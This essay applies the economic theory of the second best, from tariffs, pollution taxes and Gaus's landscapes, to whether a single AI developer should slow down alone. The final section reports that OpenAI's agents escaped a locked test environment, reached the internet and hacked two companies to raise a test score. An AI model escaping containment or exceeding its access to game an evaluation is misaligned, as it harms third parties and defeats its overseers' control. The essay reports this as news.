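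Partial cuts can help without being proportional, but other simple rules for cutting taxes need stronger assumptions. A popular one is to cut the highest tax first. In Lipsey's example of a country that imports two goods, this is sure to work if people treat the more heavily taxed import as a substitute for the home-produced good. If people use that import and the home-produced good together, lowering the higher tariff does harm when it is only slightly above the other tariff.

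The idea behind proportional cuts also applies outside economics. Suppose a mixture of two social arrangements is never worse than the worse of the two. Then a society that moves every part of itself toward the ideal at the same rate never ends up worse off than it started, because each stage is a mixture of the starting point and the ideal. The value function x·y·z has this property even though its parts interact strongly. Sen's wines lack it, and so does the choice of which side of the road to drive on. Even where the property holds, reformers need to move all the parts at once, and they often turn to approximation because they can't.

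### Keeping the ideal rule out of ignorance

In a 1977 article, Yew-Kwang Ng argued that a government that knows too little to tell in which direction the second best departs from the ideal rule should keep that rule.

Suppose the ideal tax on some good is zero, but a distortion elsewhere has made the best tax either 10 percent or minus 10 percent (a subsidy), and a planner has no idea which. Let the loss be the square of the distance from the best tax, counting 10 percentage points as 1. Keeping the tax at zero causes a loss of 1 either way. A tax of 5 percent reduces the loss to 0.25 if the best tax is 10 percent but raises it to 2.25 if it is minus 10 percent, for an average of 1.25. A 5 percent subsidy has the same average loss, so a guess in either direction is worse on average than keeping the tax at zero.

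This is the best formal argument for approximation as a default, but it requires the planner to know almost nothing about whether a tax or a subsidy is right. If the planner thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a tax is right, the best choice is a tax of 4 percent, with an expected loss of 0.84. Reformers often know at least that much. Someone who sees that a coconut monopoly has made shoppers switch to bananas has a reason to tax bananas and no such reason to subsidize them.

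Ng also assumes that each further step away from the ideal rule does more damage than the last. Lipsey replies that it need not. In a standard model of a country with two tariffs, welfare at first falls faster and faster as one tariff rises, but later falls more slowly, because no tariff can reduce welfare to zero. Lipsey finds that Ng's argument works in this model when the other tariff is low but reverses when that tariff is high.

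These disputes stem from a disagreement about how much of an economy a typical policy affects. Arnold Harberger argued in 1971 that economists can ignore most indirect effects of a small policy change. Those effects matter only in distorted markets that respond to the change, and he thought there were few of these. Lipsey thinks nearly all markets are distorted, and knows of no evidence that a typical policy affects only a few. He concludes that economists have to gather the evidence case by case.

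Lipsey denies that there are useful general rules for partial reform, but he would still treat any departure from competitive markets, whether by governments or by firms, as undesirable unless someone gives a well-reasoned argument for it. His reason is that market economies have allocated resources better than any known alternative. This claim rests on experience and doesn't depend on how closely those economies resemble perfect competition.

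### The polluting monopolist

In a 1969 article, James Buchanan gave a well-known example of an ideal rule doing harm. The rule is to tax pollution at the full cost of the damage, so that polluters take the damage into account. Buchanan argued that governments should follow it only where firms compete. A monopolist already produces too little in order to keep its price high, and the tax leads it to produce even less.

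Suppose a monopolist can sell Q tonnes at a price of 10 − Q dollars, and each tonne costs $2 to make. It maximizes profit by selling 4 tonnes at $6. If each tonne also causes $2 of pollution damage, its full cost to society is $4, and the best output is 6 tonnes, where buyers value the last tonne at $4. So the monopolist produces too little even after we count the pollution. A tax of $2 per tonne would cut its output to 3 tonnes.

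The total benefit to society is what the tonnes are worth to buyers minus the costs of production and pollution. Taxes move money from the firm to the government without changing this total directly.

| Damage per tonne | Benefit with no tax | Benefit with a tax equal to the damage | Best policy | Benefit under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 16 | 13.5 | $4 subsidy | 18 |
| $6 | 0 | 1.5 | $4 tax | 2 |

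When pollution does $2 of damage per tonne, the ideal tax makes society worse off, and the best policy is to subsidize the polluter. When the damage is $6, the ideal tax helps, though a smaller tax would help more. The ideal tax changes from harmful to helpful at about $5.33. Whether the ideal rule does harm therefore depends on the size of both the monopoly and pollution problems, so knowing that they interact is not enough to tell.

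Also, the firm in the example can pollute less only by producing less. If cleaner methods were available, a tax could do more good. Oates and Strassmann argued in 1984 that in practice the gains from pollution taxes would probably far exceed the losses from monopoly.

### Carbon prices and American cement

*Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2016) tests the two arguments on the American cement industry. Cement plants emit a lot of carbon dioxide, and because cement is costly to transport, a few firms dominate each regional market. Coastal markets also import cement from foreign producers, who would not pay an American carbon price.

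In a working-paper version, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013) used data from 1980 to 2006, when 12 cement plants opened and 51 closed. They estimated the costs of producing cement and of building and closing plants, and how buyers and importers respond to prices. They found, for example, that a 1 percent price rise reduces demand by about 2 percent. They then simulated 30 years of competition with and without a carbon price, letting firms enter, leave, expand and shrink. The data contain no carbon price, so the results are predictions from a model fitted to real data.

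The simulations compared four policies. The government could sell emission permits, which has the same effect as a carbon tax. It could give permits away according to firms' past production, or in proportion to their current production. It could also sell permits and tax the carbon in imported cement. Under all four policies, the price of a permit equalled the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, as the ideal rule requires.

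According to *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the published article, all four policies made society worse off when the damage was below $40 a ton. At $30 a ton, selling permits caused a loss of $18 billion. Higher costs led some firms to close plants, which gave the survivors more power over prices. Imports that polluted just as much replaced a large share of the lost production. Much of the harm built up over time. In the working paper, a model that held the number and size of plants fixed predicted negligible losses at a carbon price where the full model predicted large ones.

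With damage of $45 a ton, the best tax was $5 in coastal markets and $15 inland. A tax on imported carbon would raise the best coastal tax to $25. So a government that went a small part of the way toward the ideal rule would do better than one that followed it completely or one that did nothing.

These figures depend on uncertain estimates, especially of how importers respond. The working paper also left out four regional markets with more than five firms because they were too hard to compute, and market power probably does less harm there. Economists chose to study cement because it has few producers and many imports, so it is a good place to look for a failure of the ideal rule but a poor guide to how often the rule fails across industries.

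### Gaus's landscapes

Political philosophers have no comparable estimates, but in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) Gerald Gaus modeled how interactions among an ideal's parts make it hard to pursue. He pictures possible societies as a landscape. Societies with similar institutions lie close together, height represents justice, and the ideal is the highest peak.

The shape of the landscape depends on how the features of a society interact. Gaus borrows a model that the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed for genes. In this model, a society has N features, each either on or off. How much each feature contributes to justice depends on its own state and on the states of K other features. The model draws these contributions at random.

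If K is zero, the features don't interact, so switching any feature to its state in the ideal always makes a society more just, and the landscape has a single peak. As K rises, changing one feature alters the contributions of more of the others. At the maximum, where K is N − 1, a single change alters them all, so knowing how just a society is doesn't help us predict how just its neighbours are.

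Ten features allow 1,024 possible societies, each with ten neighbours that differ from it in one feature. When the features interact as much as possible, any society has a 1 in 11 chance of being better than all its neighbours, so on average there are about 93 of these local peaks. A reformer who accepted only immediate improvements would probably get stuck on one of them. Approximation would do no better, because every move toward the ideal except the last would be as likely to do harm as good.

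In this model, the share of steps toward the ideal that do harm ranges from zero to about half, depending on K. Nobody has measured K for a real society. The best evidence Gaus offers is the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who studied how communities govern themselves. They found that an institution's rules depend strongly on one another and on their surroundings, so changing one rule "may lead to very different outcomes." This is good evidence that political institutions interact, but it doesn't show how often the interaction turns an improvement into a setback.

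Strong interaction between the parts of an ideal can be harmless. In the earlier example, a right to sell land can hurt poor families where the courts are corrupt. The three sets of invented scores that follow assume that the ideal includes both honest courts and the right to sell.

| Neither | Honest courts only | Right to sell only | Both | Single steps toward the ideal that do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
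| 10 | 20 | 12 | 40 | 0 of 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 40 | 1 of 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 2 of 4 |

In the first row, the right to sell is worth ten times as much with honest courts as without them, yet every step toward the ideal is an improvement. In the second row, reformers can avoid harm by fixing the courts first. The starting point is a local peak only in the third row, where any reform made alone makes things worse. This requires what Estlund calls strong negative synergy, and showing that two institutions depend on each other is not enough to establish it.

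### Local improvement or the ideal

Gaus (2018), replying to critics of the book, illustrates the dilemma that a rugged landscape creates. In each of four areas (public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs), a society can leave decisions to markets, bureaucrats or voters. For one kind of socialist, the ideal society leaves private goods to the market and everything else to voters, and scores 100. The present society, which leaves public goods to bureaucrats and the rest to the market, scores 50.

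Letting voters decide about public goods would make the society more like the ideal. But if incomes remained very unequal, the rich might control the votes, and the score would fall to 40. Letting bureaucrats set incomes would raise the score to 60, but Gaus supposes that this leads away from the ideal. The reformer must give up either an improvement or progress toward the ideal. Gaus calls this "The Choice" and thinks it "essentially certain" to arise in an ideal with many interacting parts.

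This dilemma depends partly on how we measure closeness. The present society differs from the ideal in three of the four areas. If bureaucrats set incomes, it would still differ in three, so by a simple count it would be no further away. Gaus accepts that someone who judged the similarity of societies differently could see the same reform as a step toward the ideal, and would then face no dilemma. He concludes that people with different perspectives can help each other find improvements. But his concession also means that a landscape's ruggedness depends partly on how people describe it, which is what defenders of approximation had said about approximation's failures.

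We also can't infer much about how often approximation fails from the near certainty of facing The Choice. Suppose there are a thousand possible steps toward an ideal, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing harm. At least one step would almost certainly do harm, but on average 99 percent of them would be safe.

Gaus argues that people can be less certain about a distant ideal than about nearby improvements, and his point holds however often approximation fails. People can predict fairly well how a society much like their own would work, but they can only guess about a very different one, which may not be ideal. This is a serious objection to accepting losses now for the sake of a distant goal. It has less force against a reformer who uses the ideal only to choose among nearby options that all look like improvements.

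Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, finds the model useful but thinks Gaus is hasty to insist that ideal theorists must always pursue the ideal, since they might study it to see what they would give up by settling for a lower peak. His main objection is that the model takes each society's justice score as given, and so leaves out the reasoning by which philosophers decide which society is ideal. Gaus replies that he left this out deliberately so that the model could cover every kind of ideal. The reply is fair, but all the information about interaction is in the scores. Because the model takes them as given, we can use it to work out what follows if interaction is strong, but not to find out whether it is strong.

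Wiens also points out a problem for ideal theory. An ideal is useful for guiding reform only on moderately rugged landscapes, where approximating it will sometimes fail. Approximation is most reliable on a landscape with a single peak, but there reformers don't need to know where the ideal is, because they can reach it by making one improvement after another. On an extremely rugged landscape, closeness to the ideal doesn't indicate how good an arrangement is.

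Interaction is a problem for both Gaus's opponents and his allies. Jacob Barrett argues in *Social Reform in a Complex World* that reformers can't simply fix one injustice after another, since the solutions may interact and set back justice in the long run. The same interactions also make it too hard to work out a route to an ideal, so Barrett proposes that societies build up their capacity to experiment and learn.

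### Simulated reformers

The joint framework that Wiens proposed for studying these trade-offs has since produced some first results. In *Pursuing social progress*, Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026) used a computer to generate many imaginary sets of possible societies, then compared agents who head for the ideal with agents who only make immediate improvements.

In the first experiment, the agents could move freely and knew the whole landscape. Those who headed for the ideal always reached it, while those who sought only improvements usually got stuck, on average well short of it. In the second experiment, obstacles blocked some routes. Agents who headed for the ideal still reached it more often than the others, but a substantial share of them failed, and even those who succeeded could suffer large losses on the way.

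The first result favours ideals, but it assumes the agents have the knowledge that Gaus says nobody has. The second is closer to the situation the theorem of the second best describes, since some of what the ideal requires may be unattainable. Hankins and colleagues present both as baselines for later work, not as predictions about any actual society. They doubt that any single model could settle the debate, because a model simple enough to understand would leave out something important.

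### Finding out for a particular ideal

The cement study indicates what is needed to determine whether approximating a given ideal would do harm. The three economists had a precise rule to evaluate, a list of the obstacles that would remain, decades of data on how firms and buyers respond, and a common measure for adding up the gains and losses. With these they could say when the rule would do harm, and how much.

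To do the same for Rawls's ideal, a researcher would first have to say which features count toward closeness and which of them a society can't currently achieve. They would then have to find out whether the achievable features are still worth having without the others. They might compare countries that extended political rights while wealth was very unequal with similar countries that reduced inequality first. The most informative evidence would be of reforms that help in one setting and do harm in another. It would also matter whether governments have some way to offset the harm, as the government in Diamond and Mirrlees's model does. Finally, people would have to agree on how to weigh liberty against income, which they can't settle with data.

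Such research could produce a failure rate for a particular kind of reform in a particular kind of country. Approximation has no overall failure rate, because the rate depends on what researchers count. One researcher may split a reform into ten small steps and find nine successes and one failure, while another counts the whole reform as a single success. Changing the measure of closeness also changes which reforms count as approximation.

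The rate also depends on where societies start. In the earlier three-good example, restoring the condition y = z did harm from only about an eighth of the possible starting points, but it would usually do harm if most governments that considered the reform started in that eighth. Hankins and colleagues make a similar point about an imaginary experiment in which one group of people pursues an ideal for generations while another just solves problems as they arise. Even if someone could run it, the result would hold for one ideal and one starting point, and might differ for others.

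## What the theorem says about one developer restraining alone

Several companies are building ever more capable AI systems, and some people who fear that such systems could cause a catastrophe want the companies to slow down. Ideally every developer would do so until it knew how to make its next system safe. In practice a developer may have to decide about unilateral restraint, which means slowing, delaying or withholding AI without an agreement that binds its rivals. A developer that would rather not hold back might reason as follows:

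1. Ideally, every developer would restrain itself.
2. This developer's rivals will not.
3. Therefore, this developer need not restrain itself, or even should not.

The theorem of the second best supports part of this reasoning, because once rivals refuse to hold back, the developer can't conclude from the ideal alone that it should. But restraint can still be the right choice even if one argument for it fails. To reach either version of the conclusion, the developer needs to know what its restraint would do while its rivals carry on.

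Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, defends something close to the first premise in an essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence by several years. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a further 0.1 percent yearly risk that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilization. He argues that even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from uncontrolled AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

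On this view, even in the ideal case, the world stops delaying once further delay would add too little safety to justify it. The ideal is therefore an optimum of the kind Lipsey and Lancaster studied, where the benefits of a little more delay balance its drawbacks.

### Whether rivals' refusal triggers the theorem

On Wiens's reading, the theorem applies only when a principle of the ideal is not satisfied. General compliance is usually a background condition rather than a principle of the ideal, so rival developers' refusal to restrain themselves might seem not to make the theorem apply.

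The gap is easier to close for AI developers because the ideal is about their own conduct. If the ideal is that each developer delays, a rival that refuses to delay leaves part of it unmet by definition. The second premise then supplies what Wiens found missing from the popular argument against ideals. It would not supply this if the ideal were only that nobody releases a system that fails certain safety tests. A rival that cares nothing for restraint might still release only systems that pass, perhaps because a regulator requires it.

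Even when rivals do leave a principle unmet, the effect depends on which of two kinds of obstacle their refusal creates. In the later paper, Wiens found that a fixed limit on one quantity leads only to the adjustments people would expect, whereas an obstacle that ties two quantities together can upset the rest of the ideal.

If the rival will not delay at all, whatever this developer does, the developer should delay until another month would add as much risk as it removed. It would follow the same rule in an ideal world, although the right number of months may be very different. If the developer's restraint instead makes the rival speed up or become more careful, the developer must also count that change in speed or care, called the rival response.

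Let R be the total risk when the developer delays by d months and its rival by e months. Write R_d for the change in risk from a little more of the developer's delay, and R_e for the change from a little more of the rival's. If the best combination lies inside the range of possible delays, it satisfies two conditions, R_d = 0 and R_e = 0. If the rival's delay is stuck at zero, the developer's best choice still satisfies R_d = 0. But if the rival's delay changes by e′ months for each month that the developer waits, the condition becomes:

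R_d + e′·R_e = 0

The extra term has the same function as the correction term in Lipsey and Lancaster's proof. It is zero only if the rival does not respond or its response does not affect the risk.

### Who is choosing, and for what purpose

Lipsey and Lancaster's result concerns the best outcome a planner could reach by adjusting everything except the part it can't change. A developer controls only its own conduct. If it is the only developer willing to restrain itself, and it has the same goal as the planner, its best choice is the same as the planner's. If several developers are willing, their choices may differ from the planner's, because each could do the best it can given what the others are doing and all of them could still end up with a poor result.

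The developer's goal also matters. A developer may want profit, or may want its own country to have the most influence over what comes afterwards. Racing might serve those goals even where restraint would make everyone safer, but in that case the developer cannot use the theorem to show that racing is best for the world.

It also matters whose failings the developer cites. Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, argues that other people's expected wrongdoing is part of the circumstances a person must take into account, while the person's own unwillingness is no excuse. He adapts the well-known case of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to agree to review a paper and do it on time, but who would put it off. The professor's unwillingness does not remove that duty, but an assistant answering the professor's mail should decline the request. By the same reasoning, a developer can cite its rivals'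 refusal to slow down, but not its own managers' wish to be first.

Other people's failings can also add to what someone ought to do. In another of Enoch's examples, a bystander who sees a drowning child may not have to jump in if a lifeguard is on duty, but must if the lifeguard won't help. Likewise, if its rivals are careless, a cautious developer might be obliged to do more, such as safety research that everyone can use.

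Some people think a developer has a duty to restrain itself whatever the outcome. Lipsey and Lancaster's proof doesn't apply to this view, because people who hold it are not maximizing anything. Wiens acknowledges this limit, but adds that other arguments might still count against approximation. Carlsmith mentions two reasons for "dropping out of the race" (slowing down even if it means falling behind) that don't depend on the outcome. A developer might find it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else is going to do so anyway. Or it might want to act as it hopes everyone in its position would act, without expecting that they will.

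These reasons depend to different degrees on what other people do. If imposing a grave risk on people without their consent is wrong, it is presumably still wrong when others do it too, as murder is. Acting as one hopes everyone would act is harder to defend if doing so alone would defeat the purpose.

### Slice and Patch

In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) gives an example in which one person doing their part alone would make things worse. A patient will die, though not painfully, unless a surgeon called Slice operates and a colleague called Patch stitches the wound. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Both doctors are going golfing, and each would go even if the other stayed.

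Slice and Patch together ought to save the patient. But Slice should not cut, since nobody will stitch, and there is no point in Patch coming to stitch when nobody has operated. This is a powerful case against doing one's part alone, partly because it doesn't depend on maximizing anything. Someone who believes in strict duties to patients would also think Slice should not cut.

The case is also puzzling because the patient seems to have a complaint, yet each doctor does the right thing given what the other is doing. Estlund's solution is a "Plural Requirement", which applies to the doctors together but to neither of them separately. Patch must stitch if Slice cuts, Slice must cut if Patch is going to stitch, and it ought to be the case that both do their part.

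If AI restraint works the same way, it could be that developers as a group ought to restrain themselves although no single developer is obliged to. Each could correctly excuse itself by pointing to the others. But on Estlund's account, Slice's cutting would put Patch under an obligation. A developer that held back would similarly take away its rivals' excuse, though this would do no good if they raced anyway.

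Estlund also distinguishes what people won't do from what they can't. His example is that he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he never will. Similarly, if rival developers could slow down but won't, their refusal doesn't show that anything is wrong with the ideal of everyone slowing down.

*Replies to critics* (Estlund 2020) describes a case in which each doctor turns up and does her part on the off chance that the other will too. They save the patient, but Estlund thinks both are blameworthy for taking the gamble. The odds needed to justify the gamble depend on the stakes. Suppose that saving the patient is worth 100, a painless death 0 and an agonizing death −50. Slice should then cut if the chance that Patch will stitch is more than one in three. If cutting did no harm by itself and had no downside for Slice, any chance at all would be enough.

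### Whether restraint is half an operation

Slice creates a wound by cutting, whereas a developer that waits does not directly create a danger, and it postpones or reduces the danger from its own system. Building a powerful system without knowing how to control it is in some ways more like cutting without stitching. Restraint does harm only indirectly, if it lets a more careless rival build such a system first or leads rivals to take greater risks.

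That indirect harm could still be serious. Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if one's own country builds it first, 60 percent if the competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. When the competitor is going to rush anyway, a country that stands aside raises the risk by 10 percentage points and gives up its influence over the world that follows. In this case, lone restraint does resemble half an operation, because a partial step toward the best outcome makes things worse.

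But if the competitor holds back, rushing raises the risk by 40 points, so each country has a strong reason to hold back as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, and who each settle for smaller game if they expect the others not to help. Slice and Patch are different, because each would go golfing whatever the other did. Countries in a stag hunt might cooperate if they expected cooperation, so a country that assumes its competitor will refuse may help cause that refusal.

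Carlsmith adds that holding back can be best even when the competitor rushes, if each project adds a danger of its own. Suppose one project has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, another has a 25 percent chance, and the chances are independent. If both go ahead, the combined risk is 40 percent. If the first project waits until it is perfectly safe, the risk falls to 25 percent, even though the second goes ahead as before.

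Restraint also comes in degrees. A developer can delay for a month and watch its rivals, whereas Slice cannot make a small part of the incision and wait to see whether Patch appears. If the developer is ahead, it can also use its head start to work on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". In that case, rivals' refusal to slow down is no objection to a short delay. But the developer can delay only as long as its lead allows, which may not be long if everyone is racing.

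### Cooperating with whoever is cooperating

If each developer may cite the others' racing to justify its own, they could all race without any of them acting wrongly. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, proposed a rule that would prevent this. In his example, two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does.

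If Poof is not going to push, the best thing Whiff can do is not push either, and vice versa. So each can do the best thing possible given the other's behaviour, and they can still end up with 6 instead of 10. Telling each of them to do whatever would be best if everyone did it doesn't help, because if only Whiff listens, Whiff pushes alone and the result is worth nothing.

Regan wanted an "adaptable" moral theory, meaning one that avoids both failures. The blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) explains that the people who follow such a theory, however few, are sure to get the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. Regan proved that a theory can't be adaptable if it requires only certain acts, such as pushing or not pushing. It must also require something of people's attitudes and beliefs.

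His own rule is that people should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating. A developer that followed it would start out ready to restrain itself together with others. It would find out which other developers were also ready, and how the rest were behaving or disposed to behave. Then it would work out the best plan for the willing developers, given the conduct of the unwilling ones, and do its part.

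To use invented figures, suppose there are four developers, and each one that pauses delays benefits worth 1 to the world. Suppose also that nobody is safer if fewer than three pause.

| Developers pausing | Value of added safety | Cost of delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

If all four are racing, none can improve matters by pausing alone, so each is right that racing is best given what the others are doing. Yet they could gain 4 by pausing together. Under Regan's rule, four willing developers would all pause. If only three were willing, those three would still pause, but two would keep racing. Regan credits a similar idea to Roy Harrod, who suggested asking whether a practice does enough good when only conscientious people follow it.

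A developer that finds nobody else willing to cooperate is a group of one. Under Regan's rule, it should do whatever has the best results given what its rivals do, which may or may not mean holding back. Regan quotes the philosopher Colin Strang on a lifeboat that needs a crew of two, where a lone volunteer "can only stand and wait".

The rule limits when a developer may use its rivals as an excuse. The developer must be ready to join in restraint if the others are. Slice breaks the rule by being set on golfing even if Patch stayed, although not cutting is the right thing to do. The developer must also be right about the others. If two developers would both like to pause but each wrongly thinks the other is purely selfish, both will race and neither will have followed the rule.

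Regan's rule is demanding, since companies have reasons to exaggerate both their own willingness to cooperate and their rivals' unwillingness. Regan admits that he is mainly concerned with theory, not practice, but his rule does identify evidence that a developer should look for before it concludes that it is alone. The rule also covers rivals that are not conscientious at all. If a selfish rival would slow down in response to a pause, perhaps because it no longer feared losing, a lone developer has to take that into account.

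### A model of delay

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much can depend on such facts. Developer A can delay its system by d months, where d is between 0 and 5, and its only rival refuses to delay. With no delay, A has a 60 percent chance of arriving first, and each month of delay lowers that chance by 10 points. If A arrives first, the probability that its system causes a disaster is 20 percent, minus 4 points for each month of delay. If the rival arrives first, the probability of disaster is 25 percent, plus r points for each month that A delayed.

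Here r stands for the rival response. It is negative if A's restraint leads the rival to take more care and positive if it leads the rival to take less. The total risk of disaster is:

(0.6 − 0.1d)(0.20 − 0.04d) + (0.4 + 0.1d)(0.25 + r·d)

= 0.22 − 0.019d + 0.004d² + r·d(0.4 + 0.1d)

Ideally both developers would wait. If the rival also delayed by 5 months and became safer at the same rate as A, A would still have a 60 percent chance of arriving first, and the total risk would be only 2 percent. If the rival refuses to wait, A's best choice depends on r.

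| Rival response (r) | Best delay | Risk with no delay | Risk with the best delay | Risk with a 5-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 5 months | 22% | 9% | 9% |
| 0 | About 2.4 months | 22% | 19.7% | 22.5% |
| 0.05 | None | 22% | 22% | 45% |

A should follow the ideal fully if each month of its restraint makes the rival's system 3 points safer. But if each month makes that system 5 points more dangerous, even a short delay by A alone does harm.

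If the rival takes the same care whatever A does, A should delay for about half of the full 5 months. In the first months, A is still likely to arrive first, so making its system safer does a lot of good. Later months do less good because A is less likely to arrive first. They also do more harm, because A's system is by then much safer than the rival's, which makes it worse if the rival arrives first. Delaying the full 5 months would be slightly worse than not delaying at all, so someone who compared only those two options would wrongly conclude that A should race.

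With the other numbers fixed, A should delay for the full 5 months if r is −0.015 or lower and not at all if r is 0.0475 or higher. Between those values, a partial delay is best. The theorem therefore removes the presumption that A should restrain itself as fully as the ideal would require, but it creates no presumption in favour of racing. Within the model, the direction and size of the rival response settle the matter. (The ideal here lies at the end of the range of delays, so Lipsey and Lancaster's equations do not strictly apply to it, but the rival response changes A's best choice in the same way.)

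Rivals can also respond by changing their speed. Suppose the rival takes no extra care but slows down somewhat when A does, so that each month of delay lowers A's chance of arriving first by only 5 points. A would then do best to delay the full 5 months, with a risk of about 16 percent. A lead would also lengthen the best delay. If A could wait two months before its chance of arriving first began to fall, and the rival did not respond at all, the best delay would be about 3.4 months instead of 2.4.

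So far the goal has been to make the total risk as low as possible. Other goals give different answers.

| A's goal | Best delay if r = −0.03 | Best delay if r = 0 | Best delay if r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk of disaster | 5 months | About 2.4 months | None |
| Lowest risk that A itself causes a disaster | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| Highest chance that A arrives first without a disaster | None | None | None |

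A developer that is determined not to cause a catastrophe itself should wait the full 5 months, however its rival reacts, while one that mainly wants to win safely should not wait at all. The rival's reaction matters only to a developer that cares about the total risk, so people who agree about how rivals will behave can still disagree about restraint. When r is 0.05, waiting 5 months ensures that A's own system will not cause a disaster, but it doubles the risk to everyone.

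A developer that cares about the total risk may have no idea how its rival will react. Suppose r is equally likely to be −0.03 or 0.05. If A must choose the length of its delay in advance, the best choice is 1.5 months, with an average risk of about 21 percent. Following Ng's advice to keep the ideal rule when in doubt would be a mistake here, because a 5-month delay has an average risk of 27 percent.

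A can do better if it can wait a month, see how the rival reacts, and then decide whether to keep waiting. If the rival has become more reckless, A stops waiting and the risk is 23 percent, only 1 point higher than if it had never paused. If the rival has become more careful, A waits the other four months and the risk falls to 9 percent. The average is 16 percent. But this works only if A can tell within a month whether the rival is really taking more care, and a rival can promise to take more care much faster than it can change how it builds its systems.

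## How rivals respond when one AI developer holds back

How long a developer should wait on its own depends largely on how its rivals respond. In 2026, most leaders of the leading AI companies said publicly that they doubted one company could do much good by slowing down alone, although two of the companies did slow some of their own training.

### A change of front-runner

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a way to pause AI development jointly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase. Favaro and Clark worry that people could lose control of AI systems that undergo recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and builds its own successor.

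Favaro and Clark think a slowdown would probably be good if it gave the world more time. But they argue that a pause by one laboratory, though possible immediately, "accomplishes much less" than a joint one. A lone pause would change which company leads without starting the wider deliberation they want. And if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone might be less safe.

A joint pause would be much harder to arrange than a unilateral one. Well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. They would also have to check on each other, which would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

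The argument about the front-runner assumes that rivals carry on much as before. It also applies mainly to long pauses, since a developer with a two-month lead can stop for one month and still be ahead. A change of leader matters for safety only if the old and new leaders differ in how careful they are.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), offers rough numbers. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic develops AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance when another company in the race does, then stopping alone looks like a bad choice.

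Stopping makes a good outcome less likely if the figure for Anthropic's rivals stays at 60 percent. If Anthropic has a 40 percent chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60, or 68 percent. If it stops, the chance falls to 60 percent. But if its departure eased the pressure on its rivals enough to raise their figure above 68 percent, stopping would be the better choice. If Anthropic had only a 25 percent chance of being first, a rise to just over 65 percent would be enough.

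The numbers also rest on the assumption that Anthropic is the safer developer. Carlsmith lists the belief that one's own project is safer among people's reasons for racing, and every developer can believe this about itself even though they can't all be right.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, used to include a promise to pause alone if necessary. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

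The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally," because society should care about the total risk from all developers. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The policy adds that this has not happened yet, so the argument rests on a prediction about rivals.

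Anthropic has also made some commitments that depend on its competitors. It aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective," presumably than the other developer's.

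Under its condition, Anthropic takes more precautions when its rivals do, while OpenAI's clause lets it lower its standards when a rival is less careful. If every developer copied OpenAI's clause, one careless release could give all the others grounds to lower their standards, though the requirement about overall risk should limit how far they went. Developers that all copied Anthropic's condition might each wait for another to go first.

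OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has more recently said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. His statement is hard to reconcile with the clause. The head of Google DeepMind, by contrast, has suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

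Rivals' refusal to cooperate can also be a reason for a developer to take more precautions. Anthropic recommends that developers of very capable systems protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against the strongest plausible thieves who are outside any credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats. So if some developers stay outside, the others may need better security than they would in an ideal world, just as one tariff can justify another in Lipsey and Lancaster's example.

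### The staff petition

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

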